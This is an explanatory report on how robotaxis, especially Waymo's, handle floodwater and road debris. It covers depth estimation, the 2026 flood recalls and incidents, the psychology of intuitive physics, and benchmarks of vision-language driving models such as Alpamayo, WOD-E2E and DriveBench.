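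Fuad and Qian (2026), in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, review methods that use stop signs, pedestrians, cars and buses as references for judging water depth. Vehicles have become the most common reference because they are often present and have stable shapes. Buses vary less in height than cars, and cars stop being useful once the water covers them.

*Automated Floodwater Depth Estimation Using Large Multimodal Model for Rapid Flood Mapping* (2024) includes a written explanation of a depth estimate by a model that handles both images and text. The model estimated the depth from a photograph of a flooded road with a speed limit sign. It assumed that the sign had similar dimensions to a stop sign, which is 2.9 metres tall with its pole, and the sign itself takes up 0.9 metres of that. The water reached just below the speed limit sign, so the model estimated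 a depth of 2 metres. If the real pole were half a metre shorter, the estimate would be half a metre too high.

In another photograph, the water was well below the windows of a truck, while a car further back was submerged almost to its roof. The nearest vehicle can therefore be a poor guide to the depth further along the road.

Small errors matter because, according to Fuad and Qian, the batteries under an electric car become sensitive to water at a depth of about 15 to 25 cm. Suppose a car can cross 20 cm safely and its developers accept a 5% risk that the water is deeper. If the errors follow a bell curve, the limit is:

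Highest acceptable estimate = 20 cm − 2.06 × average error

The table applies this to the average errors that Fuad and Qian report:

| Method | Average error | Highest acceptable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Vision, with no special training | 25 cm | None |
| Length of stop-sign pole still visible | 12 cm | None |
| GPT-4o with a database of object sizes | 8.2 cm | 3 cm |
| FloodLlama, Fuad and Qian's own model | Just under 1 cm | 18 cm |

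With either of the first two methods, the car could never continue, even if the estimated depth were zero. With the third, it would have to stop for any puddle that appeared deeper than 3 cm. These limits are too strict for ordinary streets, because most puddles there are shallow and the software could take that into account. But they show how uncertainty about depth leads to needless stops.

FloodLlama's result may not hold for robotaxis. Fuad and Qian trained it on about 190,000 artificial images with depths from 0 to 40 cm, because no public collection of real street photographs has depths labelled to the centimetre. They also report 98.6% accuracy on real images, taken from TikTok videos of flooding in Detroit. People filming a flood usually point the phone at half-submerged cars, but a robotaxi may reach an empty underpass at night, with nothing in the water to help it judge the depth.

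A detailed map could help there. Standing water has a level surface, so software can find where the water's edge meets the road and compare heights:

Depth = road height at the water's edge − road height at the lowest point

If the water's edge is at a mapped height of 12.40 metres and the road dips to 11.95 metres under a bridge, the water there is 45 cm deep. But on a road with a 5% slope, misplacing the edge by 4 metres changes the depth estimate by 20 cm.

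Flooding can also make it harder for the car to find its position on the map. Malone and colleagues tested eight methods that match a camera image to earlier images of the same place. All eight matched every dry image to within 10 metres. On flooded roads, the share of correct matches fell by 5 to 8 percentage points on average for seven methods and by 18 for the other. Satellite positioning could reduce these errors, but no map shows what the flood has changed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) notes that even water that looks shallow can hide washed-out pavement or a fast current.

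### The San Antonio recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that the car detected potentially impassable water and "proceeded at reduced speed". KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that a crew recovered it from Salado Creek days later.

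The perception system had therefore detected the hazard, and the fault was in the response. Waymo defines the defect as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads, and left the cause field in its filing blank. The Next Web attributes the failure to decision software that had no hard-stop condition for water. That is plausible, but the software could also have had such a condition and underestimated the depth or the probability that the water was impassable.

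Slowing down softens an impact with debris but does much less to protect a car from deep water. If a 2,200 kg car were a sealed box 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, every 10 cm of water above its underside would support about 810 kg, and the car would float at 27 cm. With 15 cm of ground clearance, that is about 42 cm of water on the road. The tyres would lose most of their grip before the water got that deep, whatever the car's speed. These figures are rough because a real car leaks and has a less regular shape.

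The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driverless systems. Government Technology cites local reports that Waymos had previously gotten stuck in floodwater in Phoenix with passengers inside, though no one was injured.

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that narrowed the operational design domain. It used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This made a car less likely to reach a flood, but did not correct what it would do there. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

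It is unclear whether Waymo has completed that remedy. The company resumed public rides in San Antonio in September after changing its software. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists faster-reacting weather alerts, better detection of floodwater and changes to how the cars navigate around it. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also mentions the new flood detection. Neither outlet identifies these updates as the recall's final remedy or gives test results. By contrast, Waymo's 2 July report on the later recall over motorway construction zones describes the new software.

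### Atlanta and San Francisco

The interim remedy failed its first serious test within a month. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that debris had clogged the storm drains. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis' weather challenges prompt service pause in four cities*, reports that an empty Waymo was stuck in floodwater for about an hour.

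Waymo told the local newspaper that the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The advisories were only one of Waymo's inputs, but the episode shows that weather restrictions are a weak safeguard when a street can flood within minutes. They may not help at all when a water main bursts, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to that.

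The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) also describes a ride by one of its own journalists, Rachael Knudsen, whose Waymo got stuck three times:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. A remote agent had to reverse it out.
- It drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out without help.
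- Under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane, which had more water, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through. An agent reversed it again.

The first case shows that pulling over, the usual fallback for a driverless car, can be dangerous when the roadside is under water. Unlike the car in San Antonio, the car in the second case apparently did not slow down, which suggests that its software missed the water or judged it shallow.

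Waymo suspended service in six southern cities because of the storms. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports that the Atlanta pause lasted a week.

San Francisco flooded on 18 November, when 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of its cars on the road, but it did not suspend service across the Bay Area until about 11 a.m. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026), the mayor said at least five Waymo cars had stopped on flooded streets. One of them blocked the lane with the least water. Another car carrying a passenger stopped at a flooded junction, and remote staff took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

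CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one of the cars as disabled, while Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls the cars "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. A car that stalls has gone in too deep, but one that stops without stalling may be responding correctly or may be stopping for water it could cross.

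Waymo resumed service the next day. When forecasters predicted more storms the following week, it suspended Bay Area rides in advance, at 4 a.m. on 23 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that responsible operation "means knowing when to stay off the roads".

### Stopping for harmless puddles

Making the cars stop for all standing water would have prevented the San Antonio loss, but the cars would also block streets in ordinary rain. In early May, a Waymo held up traffic in Austin, apparently because of water across the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*).

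SFist suggests that the recalled software over-corrected for a problem in some earlier Waymos, which had stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles. Its evidence for the earlier problem is a video posted on Reddit, and Waymo's recall report does not give this explanation. Still, one would expect these two failures from moving the braking threshold in opposite directions.

Even a low false alarm rate would cause many needless stops across a fleet. If 3,791 cars each met 50 harmless puddles on a wet day and stopped for 1% of them, they would make about 1,900 needless stops. Each could delay an ambulance or cause a rear-end crash. Stopping also isn't always safe for the passengers, since the water may keep rising around the car.

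Self-driving software could reduce both kinds of error by observing how traffic in the next lane handles the water. In Austin and under the Atlanta bridge, other cars were already showing which water was passable. The software could give more weight to that evidence when the other vehicle is about the same height and uses the same lane. It would still need to estimate the depth itself, because a truck can cross water that would float a car, and human drivers also misjudge floods.

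## What people infer from a road scene

A human driver can't measure the depth of a flooded lane or the weight of a box in the road any more directly than a self-driving car can, but often makes a good guess. The driver relies on physical common sense to infer an object's weight, rigidity, cause and likely motion from sparse cues. Psychologists call this intuitive physics. According to *When it all falls down*, people use it to describe a scene, including hidden properties such as mass, hardness and friction, to predict what will probably happen next, and to infer what led to the present state.

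### A bag, a box and a gust of wind

Suppose a truck passes a plastic bag and a cardboard box lying in the next lane, and its wake hits both as a gust of 10 metres a second. The force on each is roughly:

Force = ½ × air density × drag coefficient × area × wind speed²

The gust pushes on a box 40 cm across with a force of about 10 newtons. If the friction coefficient between cardboard and dry asphalt is 0.5, that force will slide any box lighter than about 2 kg. An empty box of that size weighs perhaps 0.6 kg, so a box that stays still probably has something in it. The bag weighs only a few grams, so it flutters in the gust.

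A driver reaches the same conclusions without the arithmetic, and they are only probable. The box might be empty but sheltered from the gust, or soaked and stuck to the road. Suppose 30% of boxes on the road have something in them, and that a full box stays still 95% of the time and an empty one 10%. After the gust, the chance that a motionless box has contents is:

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 80%

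Because the bag moved just as the truck passed, a driver can also infer that wind moved it. If it had moved with no vehicle nearby, the driver might suspect an animal and expect it to keep moving. None of these inferences requires categorizing the object, the step where closed-set classifiers have trouble.

### The mental-simulation theory

Early studies found that people were poor at judging mechanics by eye. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* describes later work that revised this finding. People do badly with very sparse displays, but they can infer the relative masses of colliding objects, and they tense their muscles by about the right amount to catch balls of different weights.

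Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that the brain runs something like the physics engine of a video game. In their account, the brain represents the scene as objects in three dimensions and simulates what happens next in short steps. Because visual information is imprecise, it runs the simulation several times with slightly different starting positions and small unseen forces, such as a breeze or a bump. It then estimates the probability of an event from the share of runs in which that event happens.

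In a test of this, 13 people judged whether each of about 60 ten-block towers would fall. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.92 with a simulation that included the right amount of uncertainty, but only 0.64 with an exact simulation. One delicately balanced tower would actually stand, but people rated it among the least stable. The simulation with uncertainty gave the same result, because nearly every slight variation of that tower falls.

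In another experiment, people judged which way a tower would fall, and their average answer was within 45° of the simulation's for 89% of towers. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, people took the weights into account. In the hardest test, they imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. The correlation between their answers and the simulation's was still 0.86 to 0.89. Rules based on visible features, such as a tower's height, predicted people's answers less well than the simulation did.

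Battaglia and colleagues estimate that each judgement uses only about three to seven simulations. That may be enough for a tower of blocks, but it's too few to detect rare dangers reliably. Under the earlier assumptions about debris, a car should brake if the chance of harm is above 4.8%. If the chance were 4.8%, five simulations would all come out harmless 78% of the time (0.952⁵). People presumably have other ways to allow for unlikely harm, such as a habit of avoiding boxes.

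### Objections to the theory

In the first experiment of *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020), 60 participants consistently rated combinations of physical events as more likely than one of those events alone. They could not have done this by counting simulations, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. Two further experiments, with 180 and 100 participants, ruled out several other explanations and extended the result to new scenes.

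*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports two more problems. People routinely lost track of which object was which and often predicted events in the wrong order, errors that a standard physics engine would not make.

*Efficient Partial Simulation Quantitatively Explains* defends the simulation account by proposing that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant, and shows that this can explain the results in *Broken Physics*. Someone who is asked whether a ball will reach a bin might leave out the ramp that would send it there, until a question that mentions both draws attention to the ramp. Someone taking the same shortcut on a road might leave out the van in the next lane that is about to swerve round a mattress.

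Simulation may also be unnecessary for many judgements. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that sufficiently general rules could do the same job. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people relied on a quick, good-enough link between what they saw and what they did, and describes the debate as open. Drivers probably use both simulation and these quicker methods. A driver going 60 mph has little time to simulate the path of a bag blowing across the lane, but may have several seconds to imagine where a ladder working loose on the truck ahead will land.

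### Telling gloss from paint

Material perception is the ability to judge what something is made of from how it looks and moves. For example, people can tell a sheet of metal from cardboard in the wind because the metal rocks as one piece while the cardboard bends. On a wet road at dusk, it is hard to tell whether a bright streak is paint or light reflecting off the water.

Movement should be the best cue, because a reflection shifts with the viewpoint. For a driver whose eyes are at height *e*, and a lamp at height *L* and distance *D*, the reflection appears on the road at:

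Distance to reflection = D × e / (e + L)

If a driver's eyes are 1.1 m above the road and a lamp is 8 m high and 50 m away, the lamp's reflection is centred 6.0 m ahead of the driver. After the car has driven 10 m, the reflection is 4.8 m ahead, so it has moved 8.8 m along the road, while a painted line would have stayed in place.

Having two eyes also helps people tell paint from a reflection. The eyes converge on paint at the distance of the road surface, but they converge on a reflected lamp at its mirror image, which appears as far below the water as the lamp is above it. In this example the two angles differ by about half a degree, many times more than most people need to notice a difference in depth. Brightness and colour are also clues. White paint can't return more light than falls on it, so a streak far brighter than the other markings is probably a reflection, and a red streak below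 a tail light almost certainly is.

These calculations assume smooth water. Rough asphalt stretches and breaks up the reflection, which weakens the depth cue in particular. A driver who recognises a streak as gloss still can't see the paint under it and has to find the lane some other way.

### Which parts of the road drivers use

Land and Horwood (1995), in *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering*, divided following a winding road into two tasks, matching its curvature and keeping the right distance from the lane edges. Their driving simulator showed only strips of the road's edges, each 1° high. At low speed, people steered as well with a single strip 7 to 8° below the horizon as with the whole road visible. At higher speed, they also needed a second strip 2 to 4° below the horizon.

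For a driver with eyes 1.1 m above the road, the near strip is about 8 to 9 m ahead and the far one about 16 to 32 m ahead. The far strip shows how the road is about to bend, and the near strip shows where the car is in its lane. Later models often combine the two by adjusting the steering at each moment:

Steering change = a × change in far angle + b × change in near angle + c × near angle × time step

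The angles are the directions of the far and near points relative to straight ahead. The values *a*, *b* and *c* set how strongly the driver reacts to them. The first two terms keep the steering smooth, and the last returns the car to its place in the lane. Without the far point, a fast driver corrects errors only after they have grown, and the steering becomes jerky.

Rain should hide the distant lane markings first, because smooth water reflects about 75% of the light at the far strip and 45% at the near strip, according to the Fresnel equations. The driver is then left with the near markings, which Land and Horwood found to be enough for steering at low speed but not at high speed. Slowing down in rain therefore makes steering easier as well as shortening the stopping distance.

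When no markings are visible, drivers can still use the kerb, parked cars, the vehicle in front and optic flow, the pattern of movement across the whole view as the car advances. In simulator experiments, the speed of this flow influenced steering even when the road edges alone gave enough information to follow the path. Drivers may also rely on their memory of the road. Roessling and Fajen (2026), in *Does spatial knowledge of road layout play a role*, note that researchers know much less about the role of memory than about visual cues. If drivers do steer partly from memory, it would serve a similar purpose to a self-driving car's stored map.

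### People and models on the same tests

Driving benchmarks rarely test people, so the closest comparisons come from simpler scenes. In *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021), hundreds of participants watched the first 1.5 seconds of simulated scenes with rolling objects, falling dominoes or draped cloth, and predicted whether two marked objects would touch. They were right 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. None of the models that worked from video was nearly as accurate. But some models that received the exact position and shape of everything in the scene matched people on many tasks, so the main difficulty was getting that information from the video.

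*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) tested video models on the same 1,200 scenes and found that they had caught up with people, who scored 74.2%, but got different scenes wrong. People disagreed with one another 4.8% of the time, and the models disagreed with people more than five times as often. A car with human-level accuracy could therefore still make mistakes that surprise the drivers around it.

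People can also be consistently wrong. Bear and colleagues found that every category included scenes on which participants did worse than chance, often because an object teetering on an edge did the less likely thing.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests a more basic ability, judging whether a video shows a physically possible event. In an impossible event, a ball might roll through a brick, or an object might vanish behind a screen. Much of the test depends on remembering objects that are out of sight, as a driver must remember a cyclist who has passed behind a parked van. The table compares human scores with the best model results and includes two newer tests described below.

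| Test | Question | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physion | Will these two objects touch? | 74.2% | About the same (2026) |
| IntPhys 2 | Is this event possible? | 96.4% | 57.5% (V-JEPA 2, 2025) |
| PhysVista | What happens next? | – | 58.5% (Claude Opus 5.5, 2026) |
| FlipTest, real scenes | What happens in each of two nearly identical scenes? | – | 87.3% (Gemini 4 Argon, 2026) |

V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting parts of videos, scored barely above chance on IntPhys 2, where guessing would score 50%. That result is well over a year old, and current models may do much better. Still, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, give a reason to doubt even good scores from such models. They flipped and reversed videos from two older tests. A mirror image leaves the physics intact, while an upside-down video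 violates gravity. On one test, V-JEPA's prediction errors rose for the impossible versions, as they should. On the other, they rose for the mirror images instead.

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVista*, tested models that take in both video and text. Recent models improved greatly at putting shuffled frames in order, from 52.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.7% for Opus 5.5. They improved less at predicting the next event, from 48.1% to 58.5%. Some questions were about properties that nobody could determine from the video, such as how slippery a surface was, or outcomes that nobody could foresee. On these questions, GPT-6 Sol recognised the uncertainty 60% of the time, compared with 76% for the older GPT-5.2. A self-driving car needs this ability because it often can't tell yet whether a box is empty.

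FlipTest uses pairs of scenes with a small difference that changes the outcome, such as a box resting just inside or just beyond the point where it would fall off a table. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both scenes right, so guessing scores 25%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.3% on real scenes, and 93.3% when it wrote code to measure the image first. Adding a physics engine after the measurement changed fewer than 1% of its answers. As with Physion, the hard part was measuring the scene, although the physics here is simpler than that of a ladder tumbling down a motorway.

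In the same study, 11 models that generate video of what happens next did far worse. The best averaged 18.3% over real and simulated scenes, and most often produced the same outcome for both scenes in a pair. Developers increasingly promote such models as simulators for training robots.

Other tests suggest one reason for the remaining errors. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical answers about more than 3,300 video and text examples, and found that the models relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video. Such a model might assume a box weighs what boxes usually weigh, however it moves in the wind. *PhysMind* (2026) shows several scenes with differences in mass, friction or bounce where two such models predicted a collision but a physics simulation fitted to the video did not. These results don't settle whether language models can make better drivers,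 since driving rarely depends on a few millimetres.

### Where human drivers fail

Good physical intuition does not stop people from crashing because of debris. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris contributed to about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2018 to 2023, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths. The researchers read 901 crash reports from Michigan to find out how often debris was really involved, then applied those shares to national data. Their annual averages give these death rates:

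| What happened | Crashes | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object fell from or was thrown up by another vehicle | 23,284 | 17 | 7 |
| Vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 24,239 | 20 | 8 |
| Driver avoided an object, then crashed | 5,764 | 35 | 61 |

Crashes after avoiding an object were 11% of the total but caused nearly half the deaths. The driver had swerved in most of these crashes. This suggests that drivers who correctly judge an object to be dangerous can still choose a worse danger beside it, as Waymo's cars did when they drove into closed motorway lanes. The figures don't prove that hitting the object would have been safer, because successful swerves leave no crash report and people may swerve mainly for the largest objects. The estimate of 35 deaths is also uncertain, with a range of 21 to 49.

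Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, were the largest group of debris and accounted for about 29% of the Michigan debris crashes. Furniture and other lost cargo accounted for 19%. Drivers are familiar with these objects, so identifying them was probably not the problem. A driver at motorway speed may see the object too late or have no room to steer around it.

Crash risk per mile generally rises in rain, but by how much is hard to measure because nobody records how far people drive in the wet. The calculation needs both shares:

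Relative risk = (share of crashes in rain / share of driving in rain) / (share of crashes in the dry / share of driving in the dry)

If rain accounted for 12% of crashes and 8% of driving, the relative risk of crashing in rain would be (12/8) / (88/92), or 1.57. If the true share of driving was only 6%, because people drove less in rain, the same crashes would give a relative risk of 2.14. Either figure also combines the effects of poor visibility and longer stopping distances, so it doesn't measure how often drivers failed to see something.

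Human drivers make the same mistake as the Waymo that the San Antonio flood swept away. They drive into floodwater often enough that the US National Weather Service campaigns against it with the slogan "Turn Around Don't Drown". Seeing another car get through can encourage someone in a lower car to follow. A driver who crossed the same dip safely last year may also trust that memory too much.

Drivers can miss worn markings on wet nights too, and the Texas A&M Transportation Institute bases its recommended minimum retroreflectivity on what drivers can see. Cars on the Delft track detected every wet marking in complete darkness, but the conditions were too favourable to show that cars generally do better than people.

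### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair test would give people and software the same view, the same warning time and the same decision to make. Existing tests often fail to match one of these. The 96% human score on IntPhys 2 is a majority vote of three people. If their errors were unrelated, each person alone would have been right about 89% of the time. The models were scored on the best of several runs. Neither scoring choice comes close to explaining the gap between people and models on IntPhys 2, but both would matter if the scores were closer. In Physion, people practised on ten scenes, while the researchers fitted each video model's final prediction step on 1,000 scenes of each type.

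Attention is harder to equalise, because someone in a laboratory knows that a test is coming, while a driver may come across a mattress after two uneventful hours. Photographs also remove the movement and depth cues that help people tell shine on the road from paint, so people tested with photographs would seem worse at this than drivers on the road.

The comparison must also separate good perception from a cautious threshold. Suppose a person reports 90% of dangerous objects and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones, while a car reports 97% and raises a false alarm for 25%. Psychologists compare such results with a measure called d′:

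d′ = z(share of hazards reported) − z(share of harmless objects reported)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Both score about 2.56, so they are equally good at telling hazards from harmless objects, but the car brakes more readily.

Crash records would avoid the artificial setting, but public data comparing robotaxis with human drivers in rain do not appear to exist. NHTSA's crash reports can include the weather but not the miles a fleet drove in it. Even with that mileage, there would be few severe crashes to compare. If 5% of Waymo's 220 million driverless miles were in rain, that would be 11 million miles. At a hypothetical rate of one serious crash every 5 million miles, Waymo would have had about two serious crashes in rain, too few to distinguish a good record from luck. Minor crashes are more common, but human drivers often don't report them.

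The figure for human drivers would have to cover the same streets, speeds and hours, and researchers would have to decide whether to include drunk drivers and cars with worn tyres. They would also have to account for storms in which Waymo suspends its service, because counting only the miles its cars drive would compare them in lighter rain with people who kept driving in the heaviest rain.

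## Whether driving models that reason in language close the gap

Recordings of ordinary driving rarely show a sofa in the lane or a ladder working loose on a truck, but text and pictures on the internet often do. A vision-language-action model is an attempt to apply that general knowledge to driving. It takes in camera images, can reason about them in words, and outputs a driving path. To handle debris as well as an attentive person does, the model has to detect the object and draw the right conclusion about it before the car reaches it.

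### From images to a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, an open model with about 10 billion parameters, is a well-documented example of a driving model that reasons in language. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's released code to work out how the model runs.

The model takes as input 16 images (the four most recent from each of four cameras), the car's path over the past 1.6 seconds, and a short written instruction. The software cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and an encoder network turns them into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the input. The model processes image and word tokens together.

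This step already limits what the model can detect. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) gives the images' working size as 164,000 to 197,000 pixels, and *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a further step that merges patches in groups of four. If a wide-angle image covers 120° in 570 pixels, one merged token spans about 5 metres of road at a distance of 50 metres. A token can encode some detail within its area, and one camera has a zoom lens. But in the wide image, a strip of tyre 30 cm across would be less than two pixels wide at that distance.

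The language part of the model then generates an explanation one token at a time, and each token depends on the images and the preceding tokens. The explanation is usually 11 to 20 tokens long, enough to give an action and a reason, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. NVIDIA calls this explanation a chain of causation.

A third network produces the path. It begins with random values for the car's acceleration and curvature at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart, and improves them over ten rounds:

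New values = old values + 0.1 × suggested change

The suggested change depends on the stored results of processing both the images and the explanation. After the last round, the software converts the accelerations *a* and curvatures *κ* into positions. For a car moving at speed *v*, each tenth of a second brings:

Change in speed = 0.1 × a

Change in heading = 0.1 × v × κ

Distance moved = 0.1 × v

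The result is 64 waypoints, the positions the car should pass through over the next 6.4 seconds. At 75 mph, they cover about 215 metres.

As with other end-to-end systems, developers often follow training on recorded drives with reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model generates several paths for the same scene, a formula scores them, and training makes a path more or less likely according to:

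Advantage = (path's score − average score) / spread of the scores

If four paths score 9, 7, 4 and 4, the average is 6, so the first two become more likely and the others less likely. The model learns whatever the formula rewards, so a poor formula can teach it bad driving.

### The argument from general knowledge

NVIDIA argues that driving models need to reason about cause and effect to handle rare situations, especially those outside their training experience, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026). A closed-set classifier has to give a loose ramp one of its trained labels, whereas a language model can describe it as a metal ramp. The language model's training text also contains a great deal about metal being rigid and heavy, which is in principle the knowledge a car needs to judge whether it can drive over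 the ramp.

The first tests used a language model only to monitor the driving software. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), the language model reasoned step by step about which objects in a scene might confuse the car. A semantic anomaly is a combination of familiar things that has an unusual meaning, such as a truck carrying a load of traffic lights. Methods that look for unfamiliar pixels could easily miss it, because the software has been trained to recognise traffic lights. The monitor recognised such anomalies effectively, and its descriptions generally agreed with human reasoning.

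A follow-up on the same driving data, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), found that the object detector sometimes misclassified what was in the scene, and that the monitor needed accurate scene descriptions to overcome those errors. If the detector labels a ramp as a vehicle, nothing in that label prompts the language model to reason about ramps. A version that used image features directly raised false alarms for scenes that looked unusual but had no special significance.

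### Waymo's collection of rare situations

Vision-language-action models work directly from images, so they don't rely on the fixed list of objects. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded driving segments that Waymo released to test how well these models and other end-to-end systems handle rare events. Each segment is 20 seconds long and includes views from eight cameras.

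The team searched Waymo's driving logs for difficult situations, using language models that can process images and fixed rules. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, the automatic search picked out 0.1% of the distance. People then checked the results and kept about 30%, leaving 0.03% of all driving.

The segments fall into 11 categories. One of them, foreign object debris, covers animals on the road, abnormal conditions such as flooded roads, and debris that could damage the car, such as large boxes, glass and metal. So it includes both the ramp and standing-water problems.

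A car can often respond well to debris in more than one way, so comparing a model's path with the one the car actually took can be unfair. Xu and colleagues instead had trained raters choose three possible paths for the five seconds after the hazard became visible and rate each from 0 to 10. Raters deducted 2 points for a safety, legal or reaction-time fault, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency.

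The Rater Feedback Score measures how closely the model's path matches a rated one. It compares their positions after three and five seconds and divides the sideways and lengthwise errors by set tolerances. If *e* is the larger of these two ratios, the score is:

Score = rating, if e is 1 or less

Score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1), if e is more than 1

For a car that starts at 25 mph or faster, the tolerances after three seconds are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. If the model's path is then 1.2 metres to one side of a path rated 10, it exceeds the sideways tolerance by 20% and scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The software keeps the best result against the three rated paths, averages the scores at the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

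The floor gives bad paths the same score even when some are much worse than others. A path that misses the tolerance by more than 40% gets a 4, even if the raters gave the nearest path a 10, and so does a path that drives into a concrete block. The tolerances can also let a serious error go unpenalised. After five seconds, the lengthwise tolerance is 7.2 metres, so if the best path stopped just short of a flooded dip, a path that ended 7 metres further on could still get full marks.

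The table lists scores on the hidden test set. Xu and colleagues report most of the 2025 results, and the baseline score comes from *NTR* (2026). *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) compares the ten best published methods as of October 2026 with the paper's own method, which scores highest.

| Method | Year | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | 2026 | Written reasoning | 8.135 |
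| DriveMA-4B | 2026 | Vision-language-action | 8.079 |
| NTR, several models combined | 2026 | Compressed scene features | 8.046 |
| Poutine | 2025 | Written reasoning | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | 2025 | Refines random paths | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | 2025 | Written reasoning | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | 2025 | Refines random paths | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | 2025 | Written reasoning | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | 2025 | Small image network | 7.543 |
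| NaiveEMMA, the baseline | 2025 | Language model, no written reasoning | 7.528 |

Models that write out their reasoning ranked first in both years, but the ranking does not show that reasoning explains their lead. UniPlan beat two of the three reasoning models from 2025, and NTR, which appears to plan without writing anything, came within 0.09 points of the leader in 2026. The reasoning models also differ in training. Poutine's developers used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in reinforcement learning, while AutoVLA's rewarded staying close to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues consider this the main reason that Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning.

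The overall score is also a poor measure of how a model handles debris. It is the average of the 11 category scores, so a model that scored a full point lower on debris would lose only 0.09 overall. The model also plans just one path per scene and never drives it, so the test cannot show whether the model would correct an error a moment later. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and attribute it to the computing power that realistic simulation requires.

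### Answering from the image or from guesswork

A plausible answer about a road scene is often easy to guess, because most vehicles are going straight most of the time. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a test of how much models rely on the image. It has 20,498 questions and answers about 19,200 frames, which are shown clean, degraded in 15 ways, or completely black. The team tested 12 models that handle images and text.

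The table below gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what is happening in the scene, such as whether a given car is turning. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
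| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o answered questions as accurately without the picture as with it. Xie and colleagues found that models could guess the answers from the wording, because the questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the image. The larger Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 did much worse without the picture, so they were evidently using it, but with it they were no more accurate than the other models.

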